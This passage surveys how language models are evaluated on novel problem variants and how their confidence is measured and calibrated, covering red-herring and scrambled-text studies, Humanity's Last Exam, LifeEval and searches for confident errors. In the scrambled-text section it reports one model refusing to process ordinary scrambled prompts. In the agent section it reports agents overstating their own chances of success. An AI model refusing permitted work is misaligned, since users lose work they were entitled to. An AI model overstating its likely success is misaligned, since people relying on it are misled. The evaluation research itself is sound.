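Adding a passage that has no bearing on the solution avoids some of these problems, because the calculation and the answer stay the same. A mistake in the answer key would affect the original and the altered problem equally. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) used this design with 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each had a plain version and one with a red herring, an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times with a request to explain the answer and five times without, which gave more than 45,000 scored responses.

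Accuracy was 58.7% on the plain problems and about 46% on the altered ones. The estimated loss was 12.3 points, with a standard error of 2.7 that allows for variation between problems as well as between models, so the plausible range is roughly 7 to 18 points. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the passage, and the other barely changed. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points overall but did not detectably reduce the loss.

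The loss shows that one unusual feature can lead a model to the wrong method, much as the short distance did in Jo's car-wash question. It does not show that models had memorised the plain versions, because Akimitsu kept the problems private and neither version should have been in any model's training data. Part of the loss may also come from added difficulty, since a solver has to work out what to ignore. The plain version had no extra text, so the design cannot separate the effect of a misleading passage from that of a longer question. A third version with harmless padding would separate the two effects.

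The errors were hard to spot by checking only whether the explanation was coherent. Among responses to prompts that asked for an explanation, the share with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the share in which the answer followed from the model's own reasoning fell only from 85.9% to 84.6%.

In a separate exercise, Akimitsu asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. On average, they rated the altered problems 0.18 points easier than the originals, even though they got more of the altered ones wrong. The difference in ratings is only marginally significant (p = 0.071), so it is safer to conclude only that the ratings did not rise with the error rate.

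The passage also reduced accuracy more on problems that a model had rated as easy, by 17.6 points in the easiest-rated quarter and 6.1 points in the hardest-rated. Part of this difference arises because accuracy cannot fall below zero. Even without the passage, 42% of model-problem pairs in the hardest-rated quarter had no right answers, compared with 14% in the easiest-rated quarter. These results also do not show that the overconfidence gap grew because, despite the paper's title, a difficulty rating is not the probability that a particular answer is right.

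### Scrambled text

Another approach is to change how a problem looks without changing its content. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 reversible changes to the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. For example, they reversed the order of words, wrote the text along a winding path through a grid, or mixed the letters of two problems. Where a change needed decoding, they explained in the prompt how to undo it.

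Most frontier models lost little accuracy, with average drops of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did much worse. Nemotron-7B lost 53% and Qwen3-30B lost 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts. A refusal is a failure for the user but not a confident error, so a single failure rate would hide the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron-7B.

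Novelty may explain only part of this. Decoding is extra work, and the scoring counted any response longer than 32,000 tokens as wrong. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 99% of the time when the text wound through the grid row by row, but 65% when it wound column by column. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 16% to about 1%. Both layouts are unusual, so the difference is probably because a model that reads tokens from left to right has trouble following a column of letters.

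Golikov and colleagues removed the decoding step in a further test where models solved several ordinary problems in one response and only the last one was scored. All five open-weight models became less accurate on that last problem, so some of their weakness is related to long responses. These models had 7 to 120 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for the much stronger open-weight models released since.

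### Families of close variants

A tester who tries only one variant of each problem can easily miss an error that a slightly different version would reveal. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) therefore contains 136 families of four closely related prompts. The tasks are elementary. In one, the model must count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

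The results depend heavily on which of two similar-looking measures one uses. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is right, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* are right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

At *p* = 0.97 and *k* = 4, pass@4 is above 0.99999, while pass^4 is 0.97⁴ = 0.885, which means that at least one of the four attempts fails more than one time in nine. Pass@*k* is suitable when someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, but pass^*k* is the better guide when a program acts on every answer.

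Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times and estimated both measures from the number of right answers, *c*, out of *n* = 6:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If five of six attempts are right, pass@4 is 1, because any four attempts include a right one. Pass^4 is one third, because only 5 of the 15 possible groups of four contain only right attempts.

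In practice, repeated attempts are not independent. GPT-6.2 Sol was right on 97.3% of single attempts, so if its attempts were independent, its pass^4 would be 89.6%. The measured value was 95.8%, because its errors tended to recur on the same prompts. A model that always fails the same 3 prompts out of 100 and always gets the rest right has a pass^4 of 97%, the same as its accuracy on single attempts.

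Changing the prompt revealed more errors than repeating it. Each family had four prompts, and models attempted each prompt four times. The top five models scored 96–98% on single attempts, but on average they got all 16 attempts right in only 85.8% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. Success on one prompt did little to predict success on the others in its family. If GPT-6.2 Sol's results on the four prompts were independent, it would be expected to get all 16 attempts right in 84.2% of families, and it did so in 86.9%. Among the top 12 models, 61–85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one prompt.

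However, different models often failed on the same prompt. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three prompts in the family produced 11 failures in total. Such cases are worth investigating because asking a second model would probably not expose the error.

These figures do not estimate how often models fail on simple questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model on their panel had failed, which inflates the failure rate, though 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after collection ended. The originals are also no more familiar than the variants, since both are new. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the one given, or accepted a false premise, but 73% of wrong answers came from misreading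 an image.

People were not perfectly consistent either. Four people attempted each of the 136 original prompts once, without tools, and all four were correct on 86 of them (63%). The top five models had a pass^4 of 94–98% on individual prompts. Four people are not the same as four attempts by one person, but the comparison suggests that the best models, though not perfectly reliable, are no less reliable than people.

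### Whether reasoning protects a model

The evidence conflicts on whether models that reason step by step do better on altered problems, partly because studies compare different models and different kinds of change. Such reasoning might help a model detect the change.

| Change | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passage, economics (Akimitsu) | Models that reason by default against models with no reasoning mode | Losses of 11.4 and 13.9 points, not a statistically significant difference |
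| New scenario on top of GSM-Plus's changes (Singh and colleagues) | The same model with medium and minimal reasoning | GPT-5 lost 9.1 and 12.9 points; GPT-5.1 lost 18.4 and 18.5 |
| Families of mathematical and symbolic tasks (Kelly and colleagues) | Gemini 4 Carbon with high and low reasoning effort | All 16 attempts right in 97.5% and 55.1% of families |
| Families of image tasks (Kelly and colleagues) | Gemini 4 Carbon with high and low reasoning effort | All 16 attempts right in 69.9% and 66.8% of families |

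Models that reason by default lost a smaller share of their right answers when the passage was present. Their accuracy fell from 66.5% to 55.1%, a loss of about 17%, while the accuracy of models with no reasoning mode fell from 44.3% to 30.4%, a loss of about 31%. Akimitsu's conclusion that reasoning gives no protection depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. With the passage present, the reasoning models were also more likely to waver between answers, whereas the others tended to repeat one wrong answer, so asking the same question several times is a more useful check on a reasoning model.

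Golsefid's study applied graded changes to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Adding irrelevant sentences lowered the score of o4-mini, a reasoning model, only from 98.0% to 96.6%, but lowered GPT-4o mini's from 89.3% to 68.3%. (The scores on altered problems give more weight to larger changes.) Reasoning may not explain the difference, because phi4-mini, a small model without a separate reasoning mode, did not lose accuracy. Having a reasoning mode is also not enough to stay accurate on altered problems, since the open-weight models that failed on scrambled text were all reasoning models.

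Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is more informative, since nothing else changes. These comparisons suggest that reasoning mainly prevents mistakes in carrying out a procedure, which is why it helps so much on symbolic tasks. It does little when a model has misread a picture, which fits the small gain from reasoning on CounterCount's edited pictures.

Reasoning may also do little when a model misjudges what kind of question it faces. Golsefid included questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to point out the problem. The three larger models, including o4-mini, did so only 7–8% of the time and otherwise tended to calculate a number. The much weaker phi4-mini did so 47% of the time. The exact figures are uncertain because the study covered only four models and used a language model to judge the responses, but testers can't assume that turning on reasoning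 will remove these errors.

### Novel problems do not stay novel

A set of variants becomes less useful as people copy it, discuss it and train models on similar material. The contrast between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 fits this pattern, as does a smaller result from Singh and colleagues, who applied their method outside mathematics. Accuracy fell by about 5% on tasks from a 2022 benchmark but not on tasks from a benchmark released in November 2025, although the tasks also differed.

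Benchmarks can become outdated within months. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. When it launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all of its environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Models improved greatly in those eight months, and developers also had time to study the format. We can't tell from the scores how much each contributed, but the puzzles are no longer a valid example of what frontier models cannot do.

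One way to slow this down is to keep the problems private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 prompts and held back the rest. But testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company that runs it, so they are never completely private. The alternative is to generate new variants for every test, as VeRA does. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still learn the pattern behind a family of problems if developers train it on other variants from that family. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend recording which families a model has trained on and keeping some families entirely out of training. Any report of an error rate on novel variants also needs to include a date, the exact model version and where the problems had already appeared.

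## Measuring whether confidence falls as errors rise

Comparing familiar problems with novel variants shows how much accuracy falls. To find out whether confidence falls too, testers need a confidence figure for every answer in both sets. They can get these figures in four ways, which differ in cost and in the errors they miss.

### Four ways to get a confidence figure

| Method | Access needed | Queries per question | Main weakness |
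|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model | Any interface | One | The figure depends on the wording of the request |
| Read token probabilities | The weights, or an interface that exposes the probabilities | One | Little information after step-by-step reasoning |
| Sample repeatedly and count agreement | Any interface | Ten or more | Misses errors that the model repeats |
| Train a probe on internal states | The weights and a set of checked answers | One, after training | Less reliable on questions unlike the probe's training questions |

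The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it, but small changes in the request can affect the result. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 the school word problems of GSM8K and asked for an answer, an explanation and a confidence figure. When they changed the prompt to also ask for an explanation of the confidence figure, the model never gave one, but its calibration error fell from 24% to 9% while its accuracy stayed at about 97%. (Calibration error here is a root-mean-square version of ECE, which gives large discrepancies more weight.) A tester who words the request differently for familiar and novel inputs could therefore create a difference that is not caused by novelty.

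Stated confidence figures are also coarse. In Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, models without a reasoning mode gave a confidence that was a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers to one test, and reasoning models did so in 61.1%. Coarse figures produce many ties, which makes it harder to rank answers by how much checking they need.

Token probabilities are much finer. For a multiple-choice question, the tester reads the probability $p_i$ of each option's letter and rescales the figures so that they add up to 1:

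$$P_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Token probabilities can be a misleading measure of confidence when a model reasons before it answers. If its reasoning ends with "the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, even if the reasoning was weak. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare both kinds of confidence with accuracy, but they concluded that this effect undermined the comparison. They ran a limited version on GPT-4o and two Llama models. Both kinds of confidence had similar ECE, though token probabilities tended to be higher and slightly worse calibrated. The researchers could not get usable token probabilities from o3 or DeepSeek's models.

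Repeated sampling works with closed models and accounts for reasoning, because the model reasons afresh in each sample. Confidence is the share of samples in the largest group of answers with the same meaning, as in the study by Nakkiran and colleagues. With *k* samples and a true share *p*, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$. At a share of 70%, that is 14 points for 10 samples and 6 points for 50. Han and colleagues estimate that resampling on hard reasoning questions costs about 100 times as much as a single run. The tester also has to leave some randomness in the model's settings, or the samples will be nearly identical and the measured confidence will be close to 100%.

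The more serious problem is that sampling measures consistency. If a model makes the same error every time, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 does on the car-wash question, it counts as 100% confident.

A probe takes little compute to run once it is trained. But Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence can drift towards consistency on questions far from its training set, and a probe fitted to one dataset may not work on another.

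Researchers testing a commercial model usually have to either ask it for its confidence or sample its answers repeatedly. The studies below mostly use the stated confidence, which is the figure a user would see.

### Overconfidence is greatest on hard questions

Researchers often call a question hard because models got it wrong, which makes overconfidence on hard questions almost inevitable. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by using LifeEval, a test whose difficulty they could calculate in advance. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, then guesses the age at death. It also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

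US life tables give the actual probability. If the model guesses age *k* and the permitted error is *r* years, then

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the probability that this person lives to age *i* and $q_i$ is the probability that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. The best possible guess gives the highest *p*, which sets a ceiling for the question. The lower the ceiling, the harder the question.

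The researchers registered their plan before running the study and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On the hardest version, with a margin of 1 year, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability of being right was 9.6%, so the models were overconfident by about 25 points. On the easiest version, with a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by about 12 points. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s.

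The effect occurs whenever confidence falls as difficulty rises, but by less than accuracy. Between the easiest and hardest versions, the probability of being right fell by 82.4 points and confidence fell by 46.3, about 56% as much. This ratio is a useful summary of any comparison between familiar and novel inputs. It is 1 if confidence fell as much as accuracy, and 0 if confidence did not fall.

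The average conceals a large difference between models. Ten of the 11 guessed about equally well, scoring between 53.0% and 54.5% against an average ceiling of 56.8%, but the reasoning models had far better confidence figures. (The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 48.4%.)

| Model | Mean score | Mean confidence | ECE | Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 2.5 points | 0.09 |
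| Five reasoning models, average | 54.2% | 53.5% | 3.7 points | 0.17 |
| Six other models, average | 52.8% | 66.5% | 15.0 points | 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 26.7 points | 1.00 |

In the last column, 1 means that confidence did not vary with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 gave about the same confidence with 1 year of leeway as with 20. Some reasoning models came close to solving the task, so the hard-easy effect is not inevitable in language models.

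LifeEval is an easy test of whether confidence falls as errors rise, though, because a margin of 1 year is obviously harder than a margin of 20. The life tables may also have been in the training data. A novel variant often looks like an ordinary problem, so good results on LifeEval do not show that a model's confidence would fall on novel inputs.

The study's five other question sets showed a similar pattern but were less controlled. Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%, and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Across all the sets, confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The researchers dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe" instead of giving a usable figure. Dropping them may have made the models look slightly more overconfident than they were.

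An older result shows that question format also matters. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) found that GPT-4o answered 90% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with an ECE of 7 points. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard, it answered 35% correctly, with an ECE of 45 points. But when Chhikara turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test, accuracy rose to 73% and ECE fell to 4 points. Comparing familiar multiple-choice questions with novel open-ended ones would therefore confuse the effect of format with the effect of novelty.

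### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known test that publishes calibration figures for frontier models. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, mostly at graduate level. When Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) launched the test in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the seven models they tested answered 3.3% to 9.4% of questions correctly, with calibration errors of 82% to 94%.

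These calibration errors have fallen as accuracy has risen. In August 2025, the top entry on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had 25.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 50%. On the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, updated in September 2026, the top entry has 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%. Entries with less than 10% accuracy still have calibration errors of 69% to 89%.

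Much of this improvement follows arithmetically from higher accuracy. A model that gives 94% confidence to every answer is overconfident by 85 points at 9% accuracy and by 39 points at 55% accuracy. The top entry's accuracy and calibration error add up to 94%, which fits this example. For the four OpenAI models whose mean confidence Han and colleagues published, the same sum is within 3 points of the published figure.

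A better question is how confident a model is when it is wrong. Let *e* be the error rate. Right answers can have at most 100% confidence, so they cannot add to the overconfidence gap. The whole gap has to come from wrong answers, which gives a minimum for their mean confidence:

$$\bar{c}_{\text{wrong}} \ge \frac{\text{gap}}{e}$$

The table uses calibration error instead of the gap, so the last column is approximate and may be too high for better-calibrated models. The May 2026 names and figures come from Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Scale AI's results.

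| Date | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Minimum mean confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2025 | GPT-4o | 3.3% | 92.5% | 96% |
| August 2025 | Top entry | 25.3% | 50% | 67% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 74% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 68% |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 95% |
| September 2026 | Second entry | 46.5% | 20% | 37% |
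| September 2026 | Top entry | 54.8% | 39% | 86% |

The last column shows no steady trend. The top entry makes about half as many errors as the models of early 2025, but its average confidence in its wrong answers is still at least about 86%. Comparing models of similar accuracy is more informative. The second entry and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are equally accurate, but their calibration errors differ by 31 points, so at least one developer has produced a model that reports much lower confidence.

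However, a model's confidence can fall without becoming a better guide to which of its answers are right. Han and colleagues found that o3 had a calibration error of 34% on HLE, compared with 83% for its predecessor o1. When they replaced o3's confidence figures with random numbers between 0 and 100, the error was 36%. o3's answers were not clearly more accurate when its confidence was higher. Its calibration error was lower than o1's because it spread its figures over the whole scale, which reduces the error of any model that is usually wrong. The HLE leaderboard does not publish AUROC, so we can't tell whether the second entry's result has the same explanation.

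Both o3 and o1 were less confident on HLE than on GSM8K. For o3, accuracy fell by 76 points and mean confidence by 29, or 38% as much. For o1, accuracy fell by 88 points and mean confidence by only 7, or 8% as much.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

Humanity's Last Exam exaggerates overconfidence for some models because of how Phan and colleagues selected its questions. Contributors first tried each question on several frontier models, and it went forward only if the models failed or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than guessing. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts produced a question that went forward.

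Testing a model only on questions it got wrong makes it look overconfident even if it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time. On the questions it got wrong, its confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is zero. The bias is strongest for the models used to filter the questions and weaker for later ones, which fail on different questions. Some of the fall in calibration error since 2025 may therefore come from this weaker bias rather than from better calibration.

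The filter also favours questions with wrong answer keys, since a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail. If 4% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed the filter, they would make up about 22% of the 13,000 questions that passed. Human reviewers could have removed them, but Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

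In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, found that published literature contradicted or undermined about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI later did its own check and estimated 18%.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger review that covered all 2,500 questions. The reviewers accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Many of the faults they looked for concern the explanation and not the answer, so more than 668 questions may have had correct answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops its own models. Outside experts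 checked the questions and proposed corrections, and internal experts made the final decisions. Both stages also used models' answers as evidence, so some corrections may favour answers that models tend to give.

Wrong answer keys could explain some of the measured overconfidence, but not all of it. If a share ρ of the keys is wrong, correcting them can raise accuracy by at most ρ, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy by no more than that. Even if 29% of the keys across the whole benchmark were wrong, that could not explain the gaps of more than 80 points at launch. For the top entry in September 2026, a gain of 7 to 10 points in accuracy would reduce the gap from 39 points to about 30.

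The objection becomes stronger as models improve, though. The top entry's answers disagree with the answer key on 45.2% of questions. If the key were wrong on 18% of all questions and the model were right on all of those, 40% of the model's apparent errors would be errors in the key. The Center for AI Safety, which created the benchmark with Scale AI, now offers HLE-Rolling, a regularly corrected version for when models reach the highest score that noise in the original allows.

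### A comparison that may reflect scoring errors

Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, report the most extreme calibration result of the past year. They asked four models 6,000 questions each. Kimi K2 had a mean confidence of 95.7%, an accuracy of 23.3% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 72.6 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest ECE, at 12.2 points. They conclude that weaker models are more overconfident, much as unskilled people overrate themselves in some psychological studies.

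The figures for Kimi K2 are probably wrong. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best of four sentence endings, it scored 6.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, and over 1,500 questions a score that far below it is very unlikely to be chance. More likely, the scoring program could not read many of the model's answers, or the model ran out of tokens before giving them. The confidence data also have problems. Claude Haiku 4.5's figures have a mean of 86.0 and a standard deviation of 41.0, but numbers between 0 and 100 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above about 35.

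Leaving Kimi K2 aside, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean confidence stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% on all four question sets, while its accuracy ranged from 60.3% to 92.0%. When confidence is nearly constant and close to 100%, ECE is roughly the error rate. If several models all report about 98% confidence, the least accurate one will therefore look the most overconfident, even if its confidence tracks its errors no worse than the others' does.

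By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best-calibrated models in LifeEval. The same model can adjust its confidence when a question's difficulty is apparent, yet its confidence can be almost uninformative on factual questions that look alike.

### Agents can become more overconfident as they work

An agent learns more about a task as it works, so its confidence should become more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this on 499 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could use up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each call the researchers asked the model how likely it was to eventually succeed.

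All ten models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less overconfident. Each task has the same outcome whichever step the tester asks about, so any rise in mean confidence increases overconfidence by the same amount.

The Sonnet models' discrimination, measured by AUROC, also rose in the early steps, because their confidence grew quickly on tasks where they would succeed. It then fell below its starting value, because their confidence gradually rose on tasks where they would fail too. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than after the first step. A tester who measured confidence only once would miss these changes.

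Reasoning models did better than the others on LifeEval but not on software repair. On LifeEval, a model estimates a probability from facts in the question, while in software repair it has to notice flaws in its own work.

The researchers also tested whether models would lower their confidence after failing. They offered each model nine programming contracts, which earned it $1 if it succeeded and lost it $1 if it failed, so a model should accept a contract only if its chance of success was above 50%. The researchers chose tasks so that each model would succeed half the time. Every model still predicted a success rate above 50% on the ninth contract, after seeing the results of its earlier attempts. The models' decisions were roughly sensible given their predictions, so the losses came from overestimating their chances of success.

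Some models learned to be more cautious. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, but its AUROC did not improve.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Two studies from 2026 found similar problems. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, one coding agent predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time.

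### Counting wrong answers and abstentions

Benchmarks that let a model decline to answer can check its confidence without relying on the percentages it states. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists one called AA-Omniscience, which measures factual recall and hallucination in economically relevant fields. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is a penalty of 1 in Kalai and colleagues' terms, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

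In results from around the start of 2026, only five models scored above zero, which means that the rest gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. The two leaders had very different hallucination rates:

| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54% | 43% |
| Hallucination rate | 88% | 58% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 40% | 33% |
| Abstentions | 6% | 24% |
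| Accuracy when it answered | 57% | 57% |

The last three rows follow from the first two. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained about four times as often, but the answers it did give were no more accurate. It may still have declined the questions it was more likely to get wrong, if it could answer fewer of the questions overall. A tester could check this by asking the model to answer the questions it declined. If it is right much less often on those, its abstentions are informative. A low hallucination rate alone shows only that a model abstains readily, and a low calibration error can show only that it reports modest confidence.

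### Rules for reporting calibration

These problems suggest some rules for anyone who publishes or reads a calibration result.

1. **Give the gap for each slice.** Report accuracy, mean confidence and the difference between them separately for familiar problems and novel variants. Use the same prompt, answer format and settings for both, and publish the prompt.
2. **Report AUROC beside ECE, also by slice.** Pooled AUROC can be above chance merely because confidence differs between slices.
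3. **State how many answers each confidence group contains.** Small groups make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. In a group of *n* answers at confidence *p*, chance alone puts accuracy an average of about $0.8\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ away from confidence. At 80% confidence, that is 6.4 points for 25 answers and 1.6 points for 400. Han and colleagues left groups with fewer than 30 answers out of their GSM8K chart.
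4. **Give the mean confidence of wrong answers.** Unlike the gap, this figure does not automatically improve when a model makes fewer errors.
5. **Count the answers left out.** Michael and colleagues kept only questions on which every model gave a usable response, which reduced their law school set from 230 questions to 86. The remaining questions may be easier or harder than the originals.
6. **Check the answer key on confident errors first.** When a capable model is sure of an answer that the key marks wrong, the key may be at fault. A reviewer who does not know which answer came from the model should decide. The reviewer should also check a random sample of answers marked right, because correcting only the apparent errors can move the result in just one direction.

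## Searching for inputs that produce confident errors

A calibration test measures overconfidence only on the questions it contains, so it may miss a system's rarest confident errors. To find those, testers have to search for inputs *x* where the system's confidence $c(x)$ is at least τ, a threshold set in advance, such as 90%, and the answer is wrong ($y(x) = 0$).

### Why random sampling misses them

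Suppose 0.5% of a system's answers are confident errors. A tester who checks 200 random answers can estimate overall accuracy to within about 5 points, but should expect to see only one confident error, and has a 37% chance ($0.995^{200}$) of seeing none. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, a tester needs about 3/*r* random checks, where *r* is the share of answers that are confident errors. Here that is 600 checks. It is hard to tell what caused an error from a single example, and finding ten would take about 2,000 checks.

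Checking the answers with the lowest confidence finds more errors, but the system had already rated those answers as doubtful. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, argue that testers therefore need to search for confident errors explicitly. Unlike a random sample, the results of such a search don't directly show how often the system is wrong in ordinary use, so estimating a failure rate from them takes extra steps, which a later section covers.

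### The search loop

Most searches follow the same loop. For example, after learning that Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write, a tester could use the following steps to check whether a newer model has a similar weakness.

1. Collect seed cases. These can be known errors, complaints from users, rare kinds of input, or questions that the system only sometimes gets right. Here, they are questions about the papers of well-known researchers.
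2. Change one thing at a time and record the change. The tester might switch to a less famous researcher, or ask for a co-author instead of a title.
3. Put each new question to the system, and record the answer and the confidence with the same prompt and settings every time.
4. Check the answer against something independent of the system, such as a publication database. A change to the question can also change the right answer, so the old answer key may no longer apply.
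5. Keep the wrong answers above the confidence threshold. Repeat those questions a few times to separate stable errors from occasional ones.
6. Group the errors into patterns, and describe each pattern precisely enough to predict new cases. One description might be "the model invents papers for people who are better known for their companies than for their research".
7. Search near each pattern with fresh cases, including some that lack the supposed cause. If the model errs just as often on those, the description is wrong. Spend part of the budget on kinds of input that nobody has tried yet, then go back to step 2.

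The loop depends on step 4. If the tested system also checked the answers, it would probably approve the errors it makes consistently, which are the ones the search is meant to find. (The next section covers what a model can find by reviewing its own work.) A second model is a better checker but not an independent one, since Kelly and colleagues found that different models often fail on the same question.

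The safest way to check a system's answers is without relying on any model's judgement. For example, a tester can run a program to see whether it works, repeat a calculation, look up a record, or ask an expert who has not seen the system's answer. Models can still write candidate questions and sort the results. If a model also acts as the judge, the tester needs to know how often its judgements are wrong.

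### Choosing which answers to check

In the first studies, people searched for these errors themselves. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost offered them money for each confident error they found in a classifier, according to Bennette and colleagues. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues then published what they describe as the first algorithm for the task, in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016). They assumed that the tester has a large set of unlabeled inputs, a classifier that returns only an answer and a confidence score, and an expert who can label a limited number of inputs.

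One example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly in the training data, so the classifier may learn to use colour alone and label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Errors like this tend to cluster because white dogs resemble each other, so once an expert has found one, similar pictures are a good place to look for more.

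The method first sorts the confidently classified inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence. It then has to decide which group to sample next, which is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a fixed number of plays between trying new machines and returning to the best one so far. Leaving aside labelling costs and some refinements, the method picks the group *i* with the highest value of

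$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{u}_i$ is the share of errors among the labels from that group so far, $n_i$ is the number of those labels, and *N* is the number of labels from all groups. The second term is a bonus for groups that the expert has hardly looked at. Suppose the expert has found 3 errors in 10 labels from group A and none in 2 labels from group B. Group A scores 0.30 + 0.70 = 1.00 and group B scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58, so the next label goes to group B. If the next four labels from B also turn up no errors, B's score falls to 0.96, below A's 1.04, and the search returns to A.

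According to Lakkaraju and colleagues, this search works only if the errors cluster and the features used for grouping capture what the errors have in common. If a tester grouped the animal pictures by file size, for example, the search would do no better than random sampling.

### Errors found against errors expected

Counting confident errors can make a search look better than it is, because even a perfectly calibrated system makes some. Earlier studies counted any error above 65% confidence as a find, although up to 35% of answers at that level should be wrong. A method could therefore score well by choosing answers just above the threshold. Maurer and Bennette proposed a better measure in 2019, the standardised discovery ratio, which divides the errors found by the errors that the confidence figures predict:

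$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{number of wrong answers}}{\sum_i (1 - c_i)}$$

Among 100 answers at 95% confidence, 5 should be wrong. If a search finds 100 such answers and 20 are wrong, the ratio of actual to expected errors is 4, and the overconfidence gap is 20% − 5% = 15 percentage points. The ratio is more sensitive than the gap at very high confidence. At 99% confidence, an error rate of 4% also gives a ratio of 4, but the gap is only 3 points.

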